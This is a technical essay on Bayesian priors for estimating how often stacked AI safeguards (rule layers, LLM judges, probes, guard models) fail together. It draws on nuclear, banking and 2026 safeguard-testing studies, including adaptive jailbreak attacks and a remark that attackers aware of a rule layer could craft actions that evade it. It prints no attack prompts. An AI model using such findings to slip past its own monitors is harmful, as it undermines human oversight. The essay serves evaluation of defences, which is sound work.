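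The assessor in the example wants the failure probability to be at most 1 in 10,000, a target used for part of the protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain. The assessor is 90% sure that the tests are independent, and gives 5% each to positive and negative correlation. The software passes every test. If the assessor ignored the doubts about independence, confidence in the target would rise towards certainty as more tests succeeded. In the worst case consistent with those doubts, confidence rises at first but then falls towards zero. The fall comes from the 5% chance of positive correlation, since the possibility of negative correlation has almost no effect.

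A simplified version for two layers shows why. Suppose there is a 90% chance that q is 1% and a 10% chance that it is 20%. If q is 20%, there is an even chance that all the test requests are variants of one prompt, which the second layer either always stops or always misses. The second layer stops every request that testers send past the first:

| Informative failures, all stopped by the second layer | Probability that q is 1% |
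|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 15 | 95% |
| 100 | 89% |
| 300 | 52% |

The first few requests a layer stops are evidence against a q of 20%. But a layer with a q of 1% would probably miss at least one of 300 distinct requests, while a bad layer tested repeatedly on the same easy prompt would miss none. A perfect record over 300 requests is therefore evidence that the test kept repeating an easy prompt.

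This result depends on assuming that the software has some chance of failing. Salako and Zhao report preliminary results in which the conservative and ordinary answers agree much better if the software might have no faults. It would be hard to argue that an AI classifier has no faults, so the warning probably applies to safeguards. Testers can address this by varying the test prompts enough to rule out the suspicion and recording how they chose them.

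Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, extend the analysis to tests in which the software sometimes fails. They find that in some scenarios an assessor should be less confident after a perfect record than after one with a few failures. They also advise assessors to check their confidence before testing, because if it starts below a certain level, even favourable results will eventually reduce it.

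### Sets of priors for language models

Researchers have begun to apply sets of priors to AI. *HIP-LLM* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability that a language model will complete a given number of future tasks without failing. It groups tasks into domains, such as coding, and divides each domain into subdomains. Each subdomain has its own success rate with a Beta prior, whose mean and strength are shared across the domain. *HIP-LLM* uses ranges instead of single values for the numbers that govern this shared prior, which produces a band of possible distributions for the model's reliability.

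The researchers tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5 on two coding benchmarks and two reading benchmarks. GPT-4o scored 91% on one reading benchmark but only 55% on the other, so its estimated reliability depended heavily on the assumed mix of tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90% and 84%, and its estimate barely changed with the mix. The researchers had no data from real use, so the experiments demonstrate the method but can't show whether the bands contain the models' true reliability.

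An example in the paper shows how easily an analyst can understate a range. A coin lands heads in 3 of 10 flips, and each parameter of the Beta prior may lie anywhere between 1 and 3. The paper gives the range of the posterior mean as 0.31 to 0.38, but the correct range is 0.29 to 0.43. The lowest value comes from setting the first parameter to 1 and the second to 3, and the highest from setting the first to 3 and the second to 1. An analyst who updates only a few priors from a set may miss the ones that produce the extremes.

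HIP-LLM models dependence between success rates. If a model does badly on Python tasks, an assessor should expect it to do worse on C++ tasks too. Once the rates are known, however, the method treats the outcomes of separate tasks as independent, so it doesn't capture the tendency of safeguards to miss the same requests. An analyst who gave two layers a shared prior of this kind would conclude that they probably have similar miss rates, but would still multiply those rates to get the system risk. The method could be more useful for estimating q across several types of attack, since results for one type would help estimate q for others that testers have barely tried.

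### How wide the set should be

Critics object that a set wide enough to include every reasonable prior brings back the worst-case bound. Before any joint tests, Walley's set allows every value of q, so the expected system risk can lie anywhere within the Fréchet bounds, the same range the analyst had without priors.

The objection is weaker once there are data. With s fixed at 2, the upper end of the range for q falls to 10% after the second layer stops 18 informative failures in a row. That is enough to show an expected system risk of at most 1 in 1,000, whatever the prior mean. But this works only because the analyst has limited s. If the set also includes priors of unlimited weight, the range for q stays at 0 to 100% however many tests the developer runs. Troffaes and colleagues note a similar problem with the failure rate of single components, where the posterior mean has no upper limit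 if the prior mean has none.

Wide sets also perform badly on stacks with more layers. In the four-component example, Walley's set with s at 2 allows α4 to be as high as 2 / 38, or 5.3%. This is 48 times the upper limit that Troffaes and colleagues get from the analyst's expected shares. Almost all of the reduction therefore comes from prior information about an event that nobody has observed.

The opposite complaint is that a narrow set needs as much defence as a single prior, and the example supports this too. Kelly and Atwood's single prior gives the set's upper limit of 0.00109, because it has the same means and the largest s in the set. A regulator who cares about the upper limit would therefore learn nothing from the other priors. If the analyst's 0.5% should have been 5%, the upper limit would be ten times too low, and varying s would not reveal the mistake. Salako and Muhammad similarly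 acknowledge that even partly specified beliefs strongly influence the result when software must be extremely reliable.

Supporters of sets can reply that the two ends of the range don't need equal defence. To claim that a stack is safe enough, a developer has to show that the upper end is high enough to be credible, but can leave the lower end at zero. "The judge misses at most 15% of what gets past the filter" is easier to support than "the judge misses 10%, and I am as sure of this as if I had seen 20 cases". Sets also make disagreement easier to handle, because a regulator that distrusts the developer's priors can add its own, and the range can only stay the same or widen. With a single prior, the two sides would have to agree on one or argue over how to average theirs.

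### From a range to a decision

A regulator can't decide from a range alone when the limit falls inside it. If the prior mean of q is between 5% and 15%, s is at most 20, and the second layer misses 2 of 20 informative failures, the expected system risk is between 7.5 and 12.5 in 10,000. A stack with a limit of 10 in 10,000 passes under some of these priors and fails under others. With a single prior, the regulator always gets an answer, but in a case like this it depends on a choice of prior that the evidence doesn't settle.

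One response is to test more. If the next 40 informative failures include 2 more joint misses, the range becomes 6.3 to 8.8 in 10,000 and the stack passes under every prior in the set. But producing 40 informative failures takes about 4,000 harmful requests, and the developer may have to decide before then.

Another way to decide with a set of priors is to adopt a rule for choosing under uncertainty. Salako and Muhammad describe conservative Bayesian inference as a case of Γ-maximin, which ranks each option by its worst expected result across the set. The assessor accepts the software only if it is good enough under the least favourable prior. For safeguards, this means comparing the upper end of the range with the limit. The rule puts the burden of proof on the developer, which seems right for a catastrophic risk, but it can reject a stack because of one pessimistic prior that nobody finds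 very plausible. Weighting the priors by plausibility would avoid this, but it would also reduce the set to a single prior.

The least favourable prior can also differ between claims. Salako and Muhammad stress that a prior is conservative only relative to a particular claim, statistical model and body of evidence. A prior that gives the lowest confidence that q is below 10% may not give the highest chance of a breach in the next thousand attacks. If a safety case makes several claims, the analyst has to find the least favourable prior for each one and can't present any single distribution as conservative for the whole case.

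## How strongly the prior drives the answer when joint failures are few

A prior on the dependence between layers is harder to accept because test results may not correct a bad one. Testing each layer separately never corrects it, however many tests developers run. If developers send the same requests to both layers, the results will correct it, at a speed that depends mainly on how many joint misses they find.

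### What separate tests leave unchanged

Suppose a developer tests two layers on different sets of 10,000 harmful requests, and each layer misses 100. The likelihood is proportional to

p1^100 × (1 − p1)^9,900 × p2^100 × (1 − p2)^9,900.

The likelihood of results from testing each layer separately doesn't depend on the conditional miss rate, q. The results are equally probable whether the second layer would miss 1% of what gets past the first or all of it, so Bayes' rule doesn't shift weight from one value to the other. A million separate tests would determine p1 and p2 almost exactly but leave the prior on q unchanged.

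Econometricians call a quantity like this set-identified, because unlimited data would confine it to a range but not to a single value. This range is called the identified set, and for the system risk of two layers it runs from the lower to the upper Fréchet bound. Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, showed that a Bayesian can always analyse such a model by putting a proper prior on every parameter, but that for some quantities the posterior will be identical to the prior.

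Testing each layer separately can still limit the values q could take. *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification* (2020) explains that data on the identified parameters may narrow the range of possible values for the others. Since the system risk can't exceed either miss rate, q can't exceed p2 / p1. If the first layer misses 1% of harmful requests and tests show that the second misses only 0.2%, then q is at most 20%, so an analyst who had thought 50% possible must rule it out. But the tests don't help the analyst choose between values below 20%. In the running example, where both layers miss 1%, the limit is 100%, so the tests don't rule out any value of q.

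The posterior can nevertheless look informative. Suppose the prior on q is Beta(1, 9), which has a mean of 10%, and separate tests have shown both miss rates to be 1%. The analyst can then report a 95% credible interval for the system risk of 0 to 28 in 10,000, and a 61% chance that the risk is below 1 in 1,000. Given these miss rates, both figures come entirely from the prior on q. Moon and Schorfheide (2012), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models*, proved that in large samples the shortest Bayesian credible sets generally leave out parts of the identified set, while frequentist confidence sets extend slightly beyond it. They recommend reporting the estimated identified set and the prior within it alongside the credible interval. In a safety case, the analyst would then report the identified set, 0 to 100 in 10,000, next to the credible interval of 0 to 28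 in 10,000, and state that the Beta(1, 9) prior accounts for the difference.

*On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification* (2016) describes this as reasonable, since the data locate the range and the prior supplies whatever the analyst knows about the values inside it. That seems right when the analyst does know something. In a safety case, though, the developer would be supplying that knowledge. The developer benefits from a low estimate, and no amount of testing the safeguards separately could contradict what it supplied.

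### Multiple priors for the part that tests can't reach

Giacomini and Kitagawa (2021), in *Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models*, propose splitting the prior in two as a remedy. One part covers the parameters that the data can identify, here the two miss rates, and the analyst chooses a single prior for them in the usual way. The other part is the prior on the dependence given the miss rates, which the data never update. For this part, the analyst allows every prior that stays inside the identified set, so the answer is again a range.

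For a single number such as the system risk, the range of posterior means is easy to calculate. The lowest is the average of the lower Fréchet bound over the posterior for the miss rates, and the highest is the average of the upper bound. If the analyst gives each miss rate a flat prior and each layer misses 100 of 10,000 requests, the posterior mean of the system risk lies between 0 and about 95 in 10,000. The upper end is below 100 because the upper Fréchet bound is the smaller of two uncertain miss rates. As the tests continue, the range converges to the true Fréchet bounds.

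For separately tested layers, then, the method returns the worst-case bound, with an allowance for sampling error. It also measures how much of an answer comes from the prior. Giacomini and Kitagawa divide the width of the credible interval under a single prior by the width of the interval that holds for every prior in the class, and subtract the result from 1. With the miss rates known to be 1%, the Beta(1, 9) prior gives 1 − 28/100, so the prior alone narrows the interval by 72%. The same class of priors also gives the lowest and highest probability of any claim. For the claim that the system risk is below 1 in 1,000, these are practically 0 and 1.

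The part of a prior that data can't revise doesn't always matter this much. In a study of monetary policy, Giacomini and Kitagawa found that assumptions about the direction in which variables move were weak on their own, so the standard Bayesian results came largely from the prior. Adding stronger assumptions narrowed the identified set and made the results less sensitive to the prior. *Fast Posterior Sampling in Tightly Identified SVARs Using 'Soft' Sign Restrictions* (2026), which applies the method to the oil market, found that the prior had little influence on the estimated effects of a supply shock because the identified set was already narrow. For safeguards, the set is narrow when one layer is very good. If the better layer misses 5 in 10,000 requests, the system risk can't exceed that figure, so a regulator with a limit of 10 in 10,000 can approve the stack without considering q.

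The method also has a drawback, since it discards any knowledge the analyst has about the dependence. Giacomini and Kitagawa say they aren't advocating multiple priors as a norm, and suggest reporting their results next to the standard ones. In a paper with Harald Uhlig, *Estimation under Ambiguity* (2019), they accept that a single prior and a completely unrestricted class of priors can both misrepresent what a researcher knows, and develop a framework between the two. An engineer who is confident that a judge catches most of what a filter lets through needs a framework like this. But if the developer tests the safeguards only separately, the results won't narrow the engineer's range for q unless the miss rates rule part of it out.

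### Counting informative failures

Testing both layers on the same requests removes this barrier. Suppose testers send 10,000 harmful requests to both layers and record each layer's response to every request. The likelihood then splits into three factors, one for the first layer's miss rate, one for q, and one for the second layer's miss rate on requests that the first layer stopped. The factor for q is q^k × (1 − q)^(n − k), where n is the number of requests that the first layer misses and k is the number of those that the second layer also misses. If the first layer misses 1% of requests, n will be about 100, and the other 9,900 or so will add no information about q.

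The requests that the first layer stops do carry a little information about q if the developer already knows the second layer's overall miss rate from separate tests. With that rate fixed, a second layer that misses more of the requests the first layer misses must miss fewer of those it stops. The effect is too weak to be of much use. In a test of 10,000 requests, with both miss rates at 1%, the second layer would miss about 99 of the requests that the first stops if q were 1%, and about 90 if q were 10%. That count varies by chance by about 10 either way, which would hide the difference.

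An evaluator who reads "tested on 10,000 harmful requests" should therefore count only about 100 of them, the ones the first layer missed, as evidence about the dependence. If the second layer is expensive, perhaps because it relies on human reviewers, the developer can run all 10,000 requests through the first layer automatically and send only the misses to the second.

### When the second layer has missed nothing

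Suppose the testers find 20 informative failures and the second layer stops all of them. The update rule then gives a posterior mean for q of a / (a + b + 20), which depends on the prior's two parameters, a and b. Three possible priors are the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), the Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), and Beta(0.1, 9.9). The last has a mean of 1%, the value of q if the layers are independent, so it might appeal to an analyst who wants to start from independence without being certain of it.

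After the 20 stops, the posterior mean of q is 4.5% under the uniform prior, 2.4% under Jeffreys and 0.33% under Beta(0.1, 9.9). The highest is about 14 times the lowest. The exact one-sided 95% upper confidence bound from the same data is 13.9%, so the test results are compatible with all three figures and with much higher ones.

More testing narrows the gap only if it produces joint misses. The table gives the expected system risk for a first layer that is known to miss 1%:

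| Joint misses among informative failures | Uniform prior, risk per 10,000 | Jeffreys prior, risk per 10,000 | Beta(0.1, 9.9) prior, risk per 10,000 | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 4.5 | 2.4 | 0.33 | 14 |
| 0 of 100 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 11 |
| 0 of 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 10 |
| 1 of 100 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 of 100 | 3.9 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| 10 of 100 | 10.8 | 10.4 | 9.2 | 1.2 |

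In the first three rows, 50 times as much testing hardly changes the ratio. When k is zero, the posterior mean is a / (a + b + n), so as n grows, the ratio between the posterior means from two priors approaches the ratio of their values of a. The parameter a is the number of imaginary joint misses that the prior contributes, which is 1 for the uniform prior and 0.1 for the last prior. If the testers never see a real joint miss, they never learn which value of a was closer to the truth. A single joint miss in 100 tests cuts the disagreement to a factor of two, and ten make it negligible. The zero counts in the four-component nuclear example also make the answer depend heavily on the prior.

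Whether the disagreement matters depends on the claim. To meet a limit of 1 in 1,000, the expected value of q must fall to 10%. That takes 8 informative failures without a joint miss under the uniform prior and 4 under Jeffreys. A developer can collect 8 with about 800 harmful requests, which would take less time than debating the prior. A regulator who started from the uniform prior and wanted a 95% probability that q is at most 10% would need 28 such failures.

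Claiming independence is much harder. With a uniform prior, the expected value of q falls to 1% only after 98 informative failures without a joint miss, or about 9,800 harmful requests. The Jeffreys prior requires 49 informative failures, and the Beta(0.1, 9.9) prior requires none because its expected value is already 1%. Even if the layers are independent, the chance of seeing no joint miss in 98 informative failures is only 37%. One joint miss raises the number required under the uniform prior to 198. So a developer whose layers fail independently usually can't show it with a test of this size, and one who reports an expected risk of 1 in 10,000 after 20 stops must have based that estimate mostly on the prior.

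### Whether a prior should allow less risk than independence

With the Beta(0.1, 9.9) prior, the expected system risk after 20 stops is 0.33 in 10,000, a third of the figure for independent layers. The analyst in effect claims that the second layer is better than usual at catching the requests that get past the first.

A developer could build such layers by training the second layer on the first layer's misses, or by pairing a filter that is weak on foreign languages with a judge that is especially good at them. The lower Fréchet bound in the running example is zero, so a q below 1% is mathematically possible.

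Twenty stops are almost no evidence for this claim. A second layer that never missed would pass such a test every time, and an independent one would pass it 82% of the time, so the results favour perfect compensation over independence by a factor of only 1.2. The rest of the claim's support comes from the prior. Beta(0.1, 9.9) has a mean of 1%, but most of its weight is very close to zero, with a thin tail of much larger values. Before any test, it gives an 82% chance that q is below 1%. An analyst who chose this prior as a neutral version of independence has unintentionally assumed that the layers probably compensate for each other.

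Suppose the analyst instead rules out values of q below 1% and leaves the rest of each prior unchanged. After 20 stops, the expected system risk becomes 5.5 in 10,000 under the uniform prior, 4.3 under Jeffreys and 2.8 under Beta(0.1, 9.9). The ratio of the highest to the lowest falls from 14 to 2. Most of the original disagreement was therefore about whether the layers might do better than independence, and the developer probably had no evidence about that.

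Banning all prior weight below independence goes too far, though. If the second layer stopped 1,000 informative failures in a row, independence would be very hard to believe, because this would happen with an independent layer only about once in 23,000 attempts. Yet a prior with no weight below 1% would keep the estimated failure rate at 1% or higher. A sensible default for a safety case is to put a small weight on values below independence and increase it only when the developer can name the reason for the compensation, such as how it trained the second layer. The developer would then get very little credit for the 20 stops and a good deal for the 1,000.

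### Experience with pumps and bank loans

Nuclear analysts have measured how much the choice of prior matters with real failure records. At the PSAM 16 conference, Zhang, Ma and Hunter (2022), in *Developing Component-Specific Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors*, compared the generic American prior with one built from pump failures alone. They updated both on three sets of pump data:

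| Failures to start | α2 in a group of two, generic prior | α2 in a group of two, pump prior | Difference in α2 | Difference in α4, group of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior means, before the update | 2.05% | 1.12% | −45% | −62% |
| All motor-driven pumps | 1.08% | 0.97% | −10% | −25% |
| Motor-driven pumps in auxiliary feedwater systems | 3.65% | 2.46% | −33% | −47% |
| All turbine-driven pumps | 0.28% | 0.26% | −8% | −45% |

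Across all the alpha-factors compared, the pump prior lowered the posterior means by 7% to 47%. The data constrained α2 for the broad pump categories most, and the alpha-factor for failure of all four components least. That failure is the rarest event and the one that matters most for a highly redundant system. Even the largest reduction is less than a factor of two, compared with a factor of 14 in the zero-count example. The nuclear priors differ less because analysts built both from failure records, so neither can put most of its weight near zero. Both priors also draw on the same database, so any error in how its events were coded would affect both.

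Banks that lend to very safe borrowers also have few failures to learn from, and may go years without a default. Tasche (2011), in *Bayesian estimation of probabilities of default for low default portfolios*, compares a uniform prior on the default probability with a more conservative one, whose density rises with the probability. If one of 1,000 borrowers defaults and defaults are independent, the two priors give almost the same estimate, 0.20%, which is twice the observed rate.

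Dependence between borrowers changes the estimate far more than the choice between those two priors does. In Tasche's model, a borrower defaults when its financial condition, which depends partly on a factor all borrowers share, falls below a threshold. The asset correlation measures the strength of that shared influence. With the same single default, the estimate under the uniform prior rises from 0.20% to 1.70% at an asset correlation of 0.18, and to 2.72% at 0.24. It rises because one good year for 1,000 borrowers who depend on the same economy is much weaker evidence than 1,000 independent successes. Tasche took the two correlations from the Basel II rules and acknowledges that there is no convincing reason to prefer them to other values.

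Correlation also makes the prior on the default probability more influential. At an asset correlation of 0.24, a uniform prior capped at 1% gives an estimate of 0.50%, one capped at 10% gives 2.29%, and an uncapped one gives 2.72%. With independent defaults, the cap makes almost no difference. Likewise, when most of the informative safeguard failures are versions of a single jailbreak, the prior has more influence than the zero-count figures above indicate.

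Tasche estimates the correlation from two series of annual default records. The first is for an invented portfolio of 125 borrowers, with no defaults for seven years and one in the eighth. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the asset correlation is zero, because one default is no evidence that defaults cluster. Using that estimate gives a default probability of 0.20%, while fixing the asset correlation at 0.18 and the correlation between successive years at 0.60 gives 0.59%. A developer who has seen at most one joint miss could likewise mistake an estimated correlation of zero for evidence of independence.

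The second series covers companies that Moody's rated as investment grade from 1990 to 2010, with 54 defaults in 53,630 company-years. The defaults were clustered, with 39 of the 54 falling in three years. The estimated asset correlation is 0.24, and the uniform and conservative priors both give a default probability of about 0.17%. Fixing the correlations as before changes this only to 0.16%. With 54 defaults, then, it matters little which of the two priors is used or whether the correlations are fixed. But the two priors are similar, so their agreement doesn't prove that 54 defaults would overcome a strongly opinionated prior. Tasche also doesn't put a prior on the correlation itself.

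Tasche's results also bear on the suggestion that analysts should report confidence bounds instead of using priors. He proves that, when defaults are independent, the usual upper confidence bound is identical to a bound from the posterior under his conservative prior. The analyst still has to choose a confidence level. With one default among 1,000 borrowers, the bound is 0.17% at the 50% level and 0.39% at the 90% level. For a second layer that has stopped 20 informative failures, the bounds on q at the same levels are 3.4% and 10.9%. British rules at the time required banks to use an upper bound but let each bank set the confidence level, which left much of the decision to the banks, even though they preferred a low figure.

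Sometimes the data give no usable answer without a prior. *Specifying Prior Distributions in Reliability Applications* (Tian, Lewis-Beck and colleagues, 2022) describes a stock of about 20,000 US Navy missiles, of which 1,940 had been launched and 3 had failed because of their rocket motors. The Navy wanted to know what share of motors would fail at 20 years of age. The data alone gave a 95% confidence interval of 2.3% to 99.99%. But engineers knew that the number describing how sharply failures increase with age is usually below 4 for this kind of wear, whereas the best fit to the data was about 8. The paper recommends an informative prior on this one parameter, which engineers understand, and a weak prior on the rest. Here a prior that dominates the answer is acceptable because engineers learned it from other equipment. A developer would need comparable experience with similar pairs of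 layers to justify a dominant prior on q.

### When a prior on one number distorts another

Priors can also distort the estimated dependence when the prior on the dependence itself is centred on the true value. Pinera-Esquivel (2024), in *Estimating Default Probability and Correlation Using Stan*, simulated 20 periods of loan defaults with a true default probability of 1% and a true correlation of 0.5, using the same kind of shared-factor model as Tasche. With fairly weak priors, the estimated correlation was close to the true value. As he made the priors progressively stronger, the posterior for the correlation narrowed but moved towards 0.7, even though its prior was centred on 0.5.

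The likely explanation is that he strengthened two priors at once. The prior on the default probability had a mean of 20%, which is 20 times the true value, and as it became stronger it pulled the estimated default probability upwards. The simulated data still contained mostly quiet periods with very few defaults. In this model, the default rate in a typical period, when the shared factor is at its average, is

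Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) / √(1 − ρ)),

where p is the default probability, ρ is the correlation and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With p at 1% and ρ at 0.5, this is 0.05%. With p at 5%, the typical rate is still 0.05% if ρ is 0.75. A model that is forced to accept too high a default probability can therefore keep its fit to the quiet periods by raising the correlation, which concentrates the extra defaults in a few terrible ones.

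Pinera-Esquivel says that the behaviour of the default probability affects the inference about the correlation, and that strengthening the correlation prior further would pull the estimate back towards 0.5. However, he didn't vary the two priors separately and used only one simulated series, so the explanation is plausible but unproven.

The same distortion can't occur in the simplest test of two layers, where testers record each layer's result on every shared request. The likelihood then has separate factors for the first layer's miss rate and q, so a bad prior on one doesn't affect the estimate of the other as long as the two priors are independent. The distortion can occur when the records are less complete. Suppose an analyst knows only that 10 of 10,000 harmful requests got past both layers, and has a strong but mistaken prior that the first layer misses 2% of requests when it really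 misses 1%. The analyst will put q at about 5% instead of 10%. The estimate of the current system risk will still be correct, because the two errors cancel. But if the developer later replaces the first layer with one that misses 4%, and q stays the same, the analyst will predict a system risk of 20 in 10,000 when the true figure is 40.

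## What measured joint failures of AI safeguards can and cannot tell a prior

Joint misses settle disagreements between priors, and two studies from 2026 recorded enough of them to do so for particular pairs of AI safeguards. It is less clear whether their results should shape the prior for a different stack, because that depends on what the testers counted as a miss, which requests they used and how hard anyone tried to get past the layers.

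### A rule paired with a judge, and two judges paired

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, published in October 2026, Chenglin Yang tested safeguards that decide whether an AI agent may carry out a proposed action, such as deleting a database. One layer was a set of 174 handwritten rules that match patterns in the action's text. The other four were language models acting as judges: Anthropic's Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, and a model recorded as GPT-5.5. Every layer evaluated the same 1,119 labelled actions, 560 of which should be blocked. Nobody adapted the actions to get past the layers.

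The rule layer missed 75 of the 560 actions and the Opus judge missed 59. If they failed independently, both would miss about 8 of the same actions, and Yang found 7. The Haiku judge also missed 59. If Haiku and Opus failed independently, both would miss about 6 of the same actions, but they missed 29 of the same actions.

| First layer, then second layer | Misses by the first layer | Joint misses | Posterior mean of q, uniform prior | Posterior mean of q, Beta(0.1, 9.9) prior |
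|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, then Opus | 75 | 7 | 10.4% | 8.4% |
| Haiku, then Opus | 59 | 29 | 49.2% | 42.2% |

In these tests, the data outweigh the prior. The two priors have means of 50% and 1% for q, the conditional miss rate, but after the tests the resulting estimates of q differ by a factor of only about 1.2 for either pair, compared with a factor of 14 after 20 tests without a joint miss.

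The contrast between the two pairs holds more widely. Phi, the correlation between two layers' misses, was between −0.04 and 0.04 for the four pairs that combined the rule layer with a judge, and between 0.15 and 0.60 for the six pairs of judges. Yang also tested a judge from another vendor, DeepSeek, and found no clear benefit from mixing vendors. Bhardwaj and colleagues found a similar result for agents that hand work to each other. An analyst building a prior from structural facts therefore has some reason to expect a lower q when the second layer works by a different mechanism, but little reason to expect one just because another company made it.

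The miss rates are much less stable than this pattern. When Yang repeated the test with an older version of Sonnet, its misses fell from 95 to 21, but the judges still failed together far more than the rules and a judge did. Developers can't always control which version they get. In 50 of the 112 batches Yang sent to Opus, a version other than the one requested answered.

### Whether an escalation counts as a miss

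A layer in this test could also escalate an action to a human reviewer. GPT-5.5 did so for 47 of the 560 actions, far more often than any other layer. Yang therefore reports every result twice, once counting an escalation as a stop and once counting it as a miss. The figures above count it as a stop.

The rules and Opus have 7 joint misses whether an escalation counts as a stop or as a miss. Haiku and GPT-5.5 have 6 if it counts as a stop and 31 if it counts as a miss. With Haiku as the first layer and a uniform prior, the posterior mean of q is 11% when escalations count as stops and 41% when they count as misses. Switching to the Beta(0.1, 9.9) prior lowers these figures only to 9% and 36%. For this pair, the definition of a miss affects the estimate far more than the choice of prior does.

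The right definition of a miss depends on how often human reviewers stop escalated actions, and Yang's test had no reviewers. All 25 of the extra joint misses involve at least one escalation. If reviewers stopped nine in ten of those actions, about 8.5 of the 560 harmful actions would get through, or 1.5%. If they stopped only half, 3.3% would get through. A safety case that counts escalations as stops relies on human review as a further layer, and needs evidence on how often reviewers miss harmful actions.

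### How pooling can hide dependence

The 560 actions came from three collections. The rule layer's developers used the internal collection to tune their rules. They wrote the independent collection later, and added a rule whenever a case exposed a gap. The external collection covers areas such as cloud credentials and software supply chains, which the rules weren't designed for. The rule layer missed 52.9% of the harmful actions in the external collection, compared with about 6% in the other two.

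| Collection | Harmful actions | Missed by the rules | Missed by the rules and Opus | Share of the rules' misses that Opus also missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | 129 | 8 | 0 | 0% |
| Independent | 344 | 21 | 6 | 29% |
| External | 87 | 46 | 1 | 2% |

The external collection supplies 46 of the 75 informative failures, so it has the most influence on the pooled estimate of q. With a uniform prior, the posterior mean is 30% on the independent collection and 4% on the external one, so the pooled 10% describes neither well. The system's risk in use will depend on the mix of actions the agent proposes, which the test can't measure.

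Pooling also makes these two layers look more independent than they may be. Opus missed only 1 of the 87 external actions, where the rules were weak, but 58 of the other 473. If the layers failed independently within each collection, they would share about 4 misses in total, not the 8 predicted from the pooled data. The 7 that Yang observed exceed that 4, though the excess could be chance. In a test that allows for the differences between collections, the odds ratio is 2.2, where 1 means independence, with a p-value of 0.17. The odds ratios for the other three judges are also above 1, but none is statistically significant.

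Yang tried to show that the rule layer and the judges were close to independent, and couldn't. The main criterion required an odds ratio between 0.5 and 2, and none of the four pairs met it, mostly because there were too few joint misses. All four met a looser criterion, but so did a pair of judges that clearly fail together, so Yang rejected that criterion as uninformative. For the rules and Opus, the exact 95% confidence interval for q runs from 3.8% to 18.3%. Opus's ordinary miss rate of 10.5% is near the middle, so the data are consistent with independence but also with substantial dependence in either direction.

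Results were worse on a collection of risky shell commands from another research team. Each layer missed most of the 558 commands that Yang analysed. On a scale where 0 is complete dependence and 1 is independence, pairs combining the rules with a judge scored 0.43 to 0.49, compared with 0.86 to 1.10 on the main collections. Pairs of judges scored only 0.11 to 0.19. A developer who based a prior on the main collections would have been right about which kind of pair was better, but would have overestimated by how much.

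An attacker could also shift the mix on purpose. The rules match text, so an attacker who knew them could propose only actions that match none of them. The rule layer would then miss every action, and the system risk would equal the judge's miss rate on those actions, even if the two layers had looked independent in testing.

### Carrying a result over to better layers

The rules, Haiku and Opus each missed between 10% and 14% of harmful actions, over ten times the rate in the running example, where each layer misses 1%. An analyst who wants to use Yang's results for better layers has to assume that some measure of dependence stays the same as miss rates fall. The choice of measure makes a large difference:

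| Measure assumed to stay the same | System risk per 10,000 for a rule layer and a judge that each miss 1% | System risk per 10,000 for two judges that each miss 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional miss rate q | 9.3 | 49 |
| Phi | Impossible (below zero) | 44 |
| Odds ratio | 0.9 | 12 |

Copying q is clearly wrong for the rule layer and the judge. A q of 9% is close to independence when the judge misses 10.5% of all harmful actions, but it indicates strong dependence when the judge misses only 1%. The slightly negative phi can't be reused either, because it would make the system risk negative. For the two judges, all three measures indicate dependence, but the highest resulting risk is four times the lowest. Nobody has shown which measure is most stable as safeguards improve. An analyst could at least calculate the risk under each measure and make the prior wide enough to include all the results.

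Improving only one layer can also make an old estimate of q wrong. Yang added cloud rules to the rule layer, which reduced its misses on the external collection from 46 to 29. But all four judges already stopped each of the 17 actions that the new rules caught, so the joint misses didn't change. The rules and Sonnet missed the same 3 actions before and after the change, so q rose from 6.5% to 10.3%. An analyst who kept the old q would have predicted that the system risk would fall from 3.4% to 2.2%, but it stayed at 3.4%.

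### Three measurements that are easy to confuse

Alotaibi and Ahmed, unlike Yang, tested safeguards against attackers who adapted to them. They protected two small open-weight models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B, with seven safeguards, including a filter that flags improbable text, two probes that read the model's internal activations, and a guard model that classifies prompts and responses. The attackers tried to get 100 harmful behaviours past each safeguard, in three separate runs.

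The study distinguishes three quantities that earlier work had tended to run together:

| Quantity | Question it answers | Main result on Vicuna |
|---|---|---|
| Shared vulnerable behaviours | Can attackers get the same harmful behaviour past each safeguard, using a different prompt for each? | Correlations of 0.49 to 0.65 for pairs without the guard model, against 0.62 with no safeguard |
| Failure on the same input | Do two safeguards miss the same prompt? | Four of the seven safeguards changed almost nothing |
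| Failure of the assembled stack | Can attackers get past all the safeguards running together? | 57% success against six safeguards, when separate tests predicted 47% |

Only failure on the same input corresponds to q as defined here, so the correlations for shared behaviours are not estimates of phi. Using a phi of 0.6 for two layers that each miss 1% would give a system risk of 60 in 10,000. Even with no safeguard in place, two runs of the same attack on Vicuna had an average correlation of 0.62, and no pair of safeguards exceeded this control by more than 0.03. The control itself varied between 0.56 and 0.66.

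Much of the correlation arises because some harmful behaviours are easier to elicit than others. Adjusting for this removed 71% of the correlation on Vicuna and 34% on Llama-2. Yang attempted a similar calculation for pairs of judges and got between 32% and 62%, depending on the definition of a miss and the measure of difficulty. In both studies the layers clearly fail together, but the data can't show how much of this comes from the layers and how much from the requests. The difference matters to a developer deciding whether to replace a layer, because a new layer may well struggle with the same hard requests.

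Alotaibi and Ahmed ran every safeguard on the same 800 prompts to measure failure on the same input. The failures of the text filter and one of the probes had a correlation of 1 because neither blocked a single prompt, so both passed on whatever Vicuna answered. A q of 100% is correct for that pair at those settings, but it doesn't show how the two would fail at stricter thresholds. Low correlations can also mislead. The filter stopped nothing that the guard model missed, yet their correlation was only 0.07, which could be mistaken for near independence. Their miss rates were so different that the correlation could not have been higher. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend including an unprotected model in every such test, which would reveal layers that do nothing.

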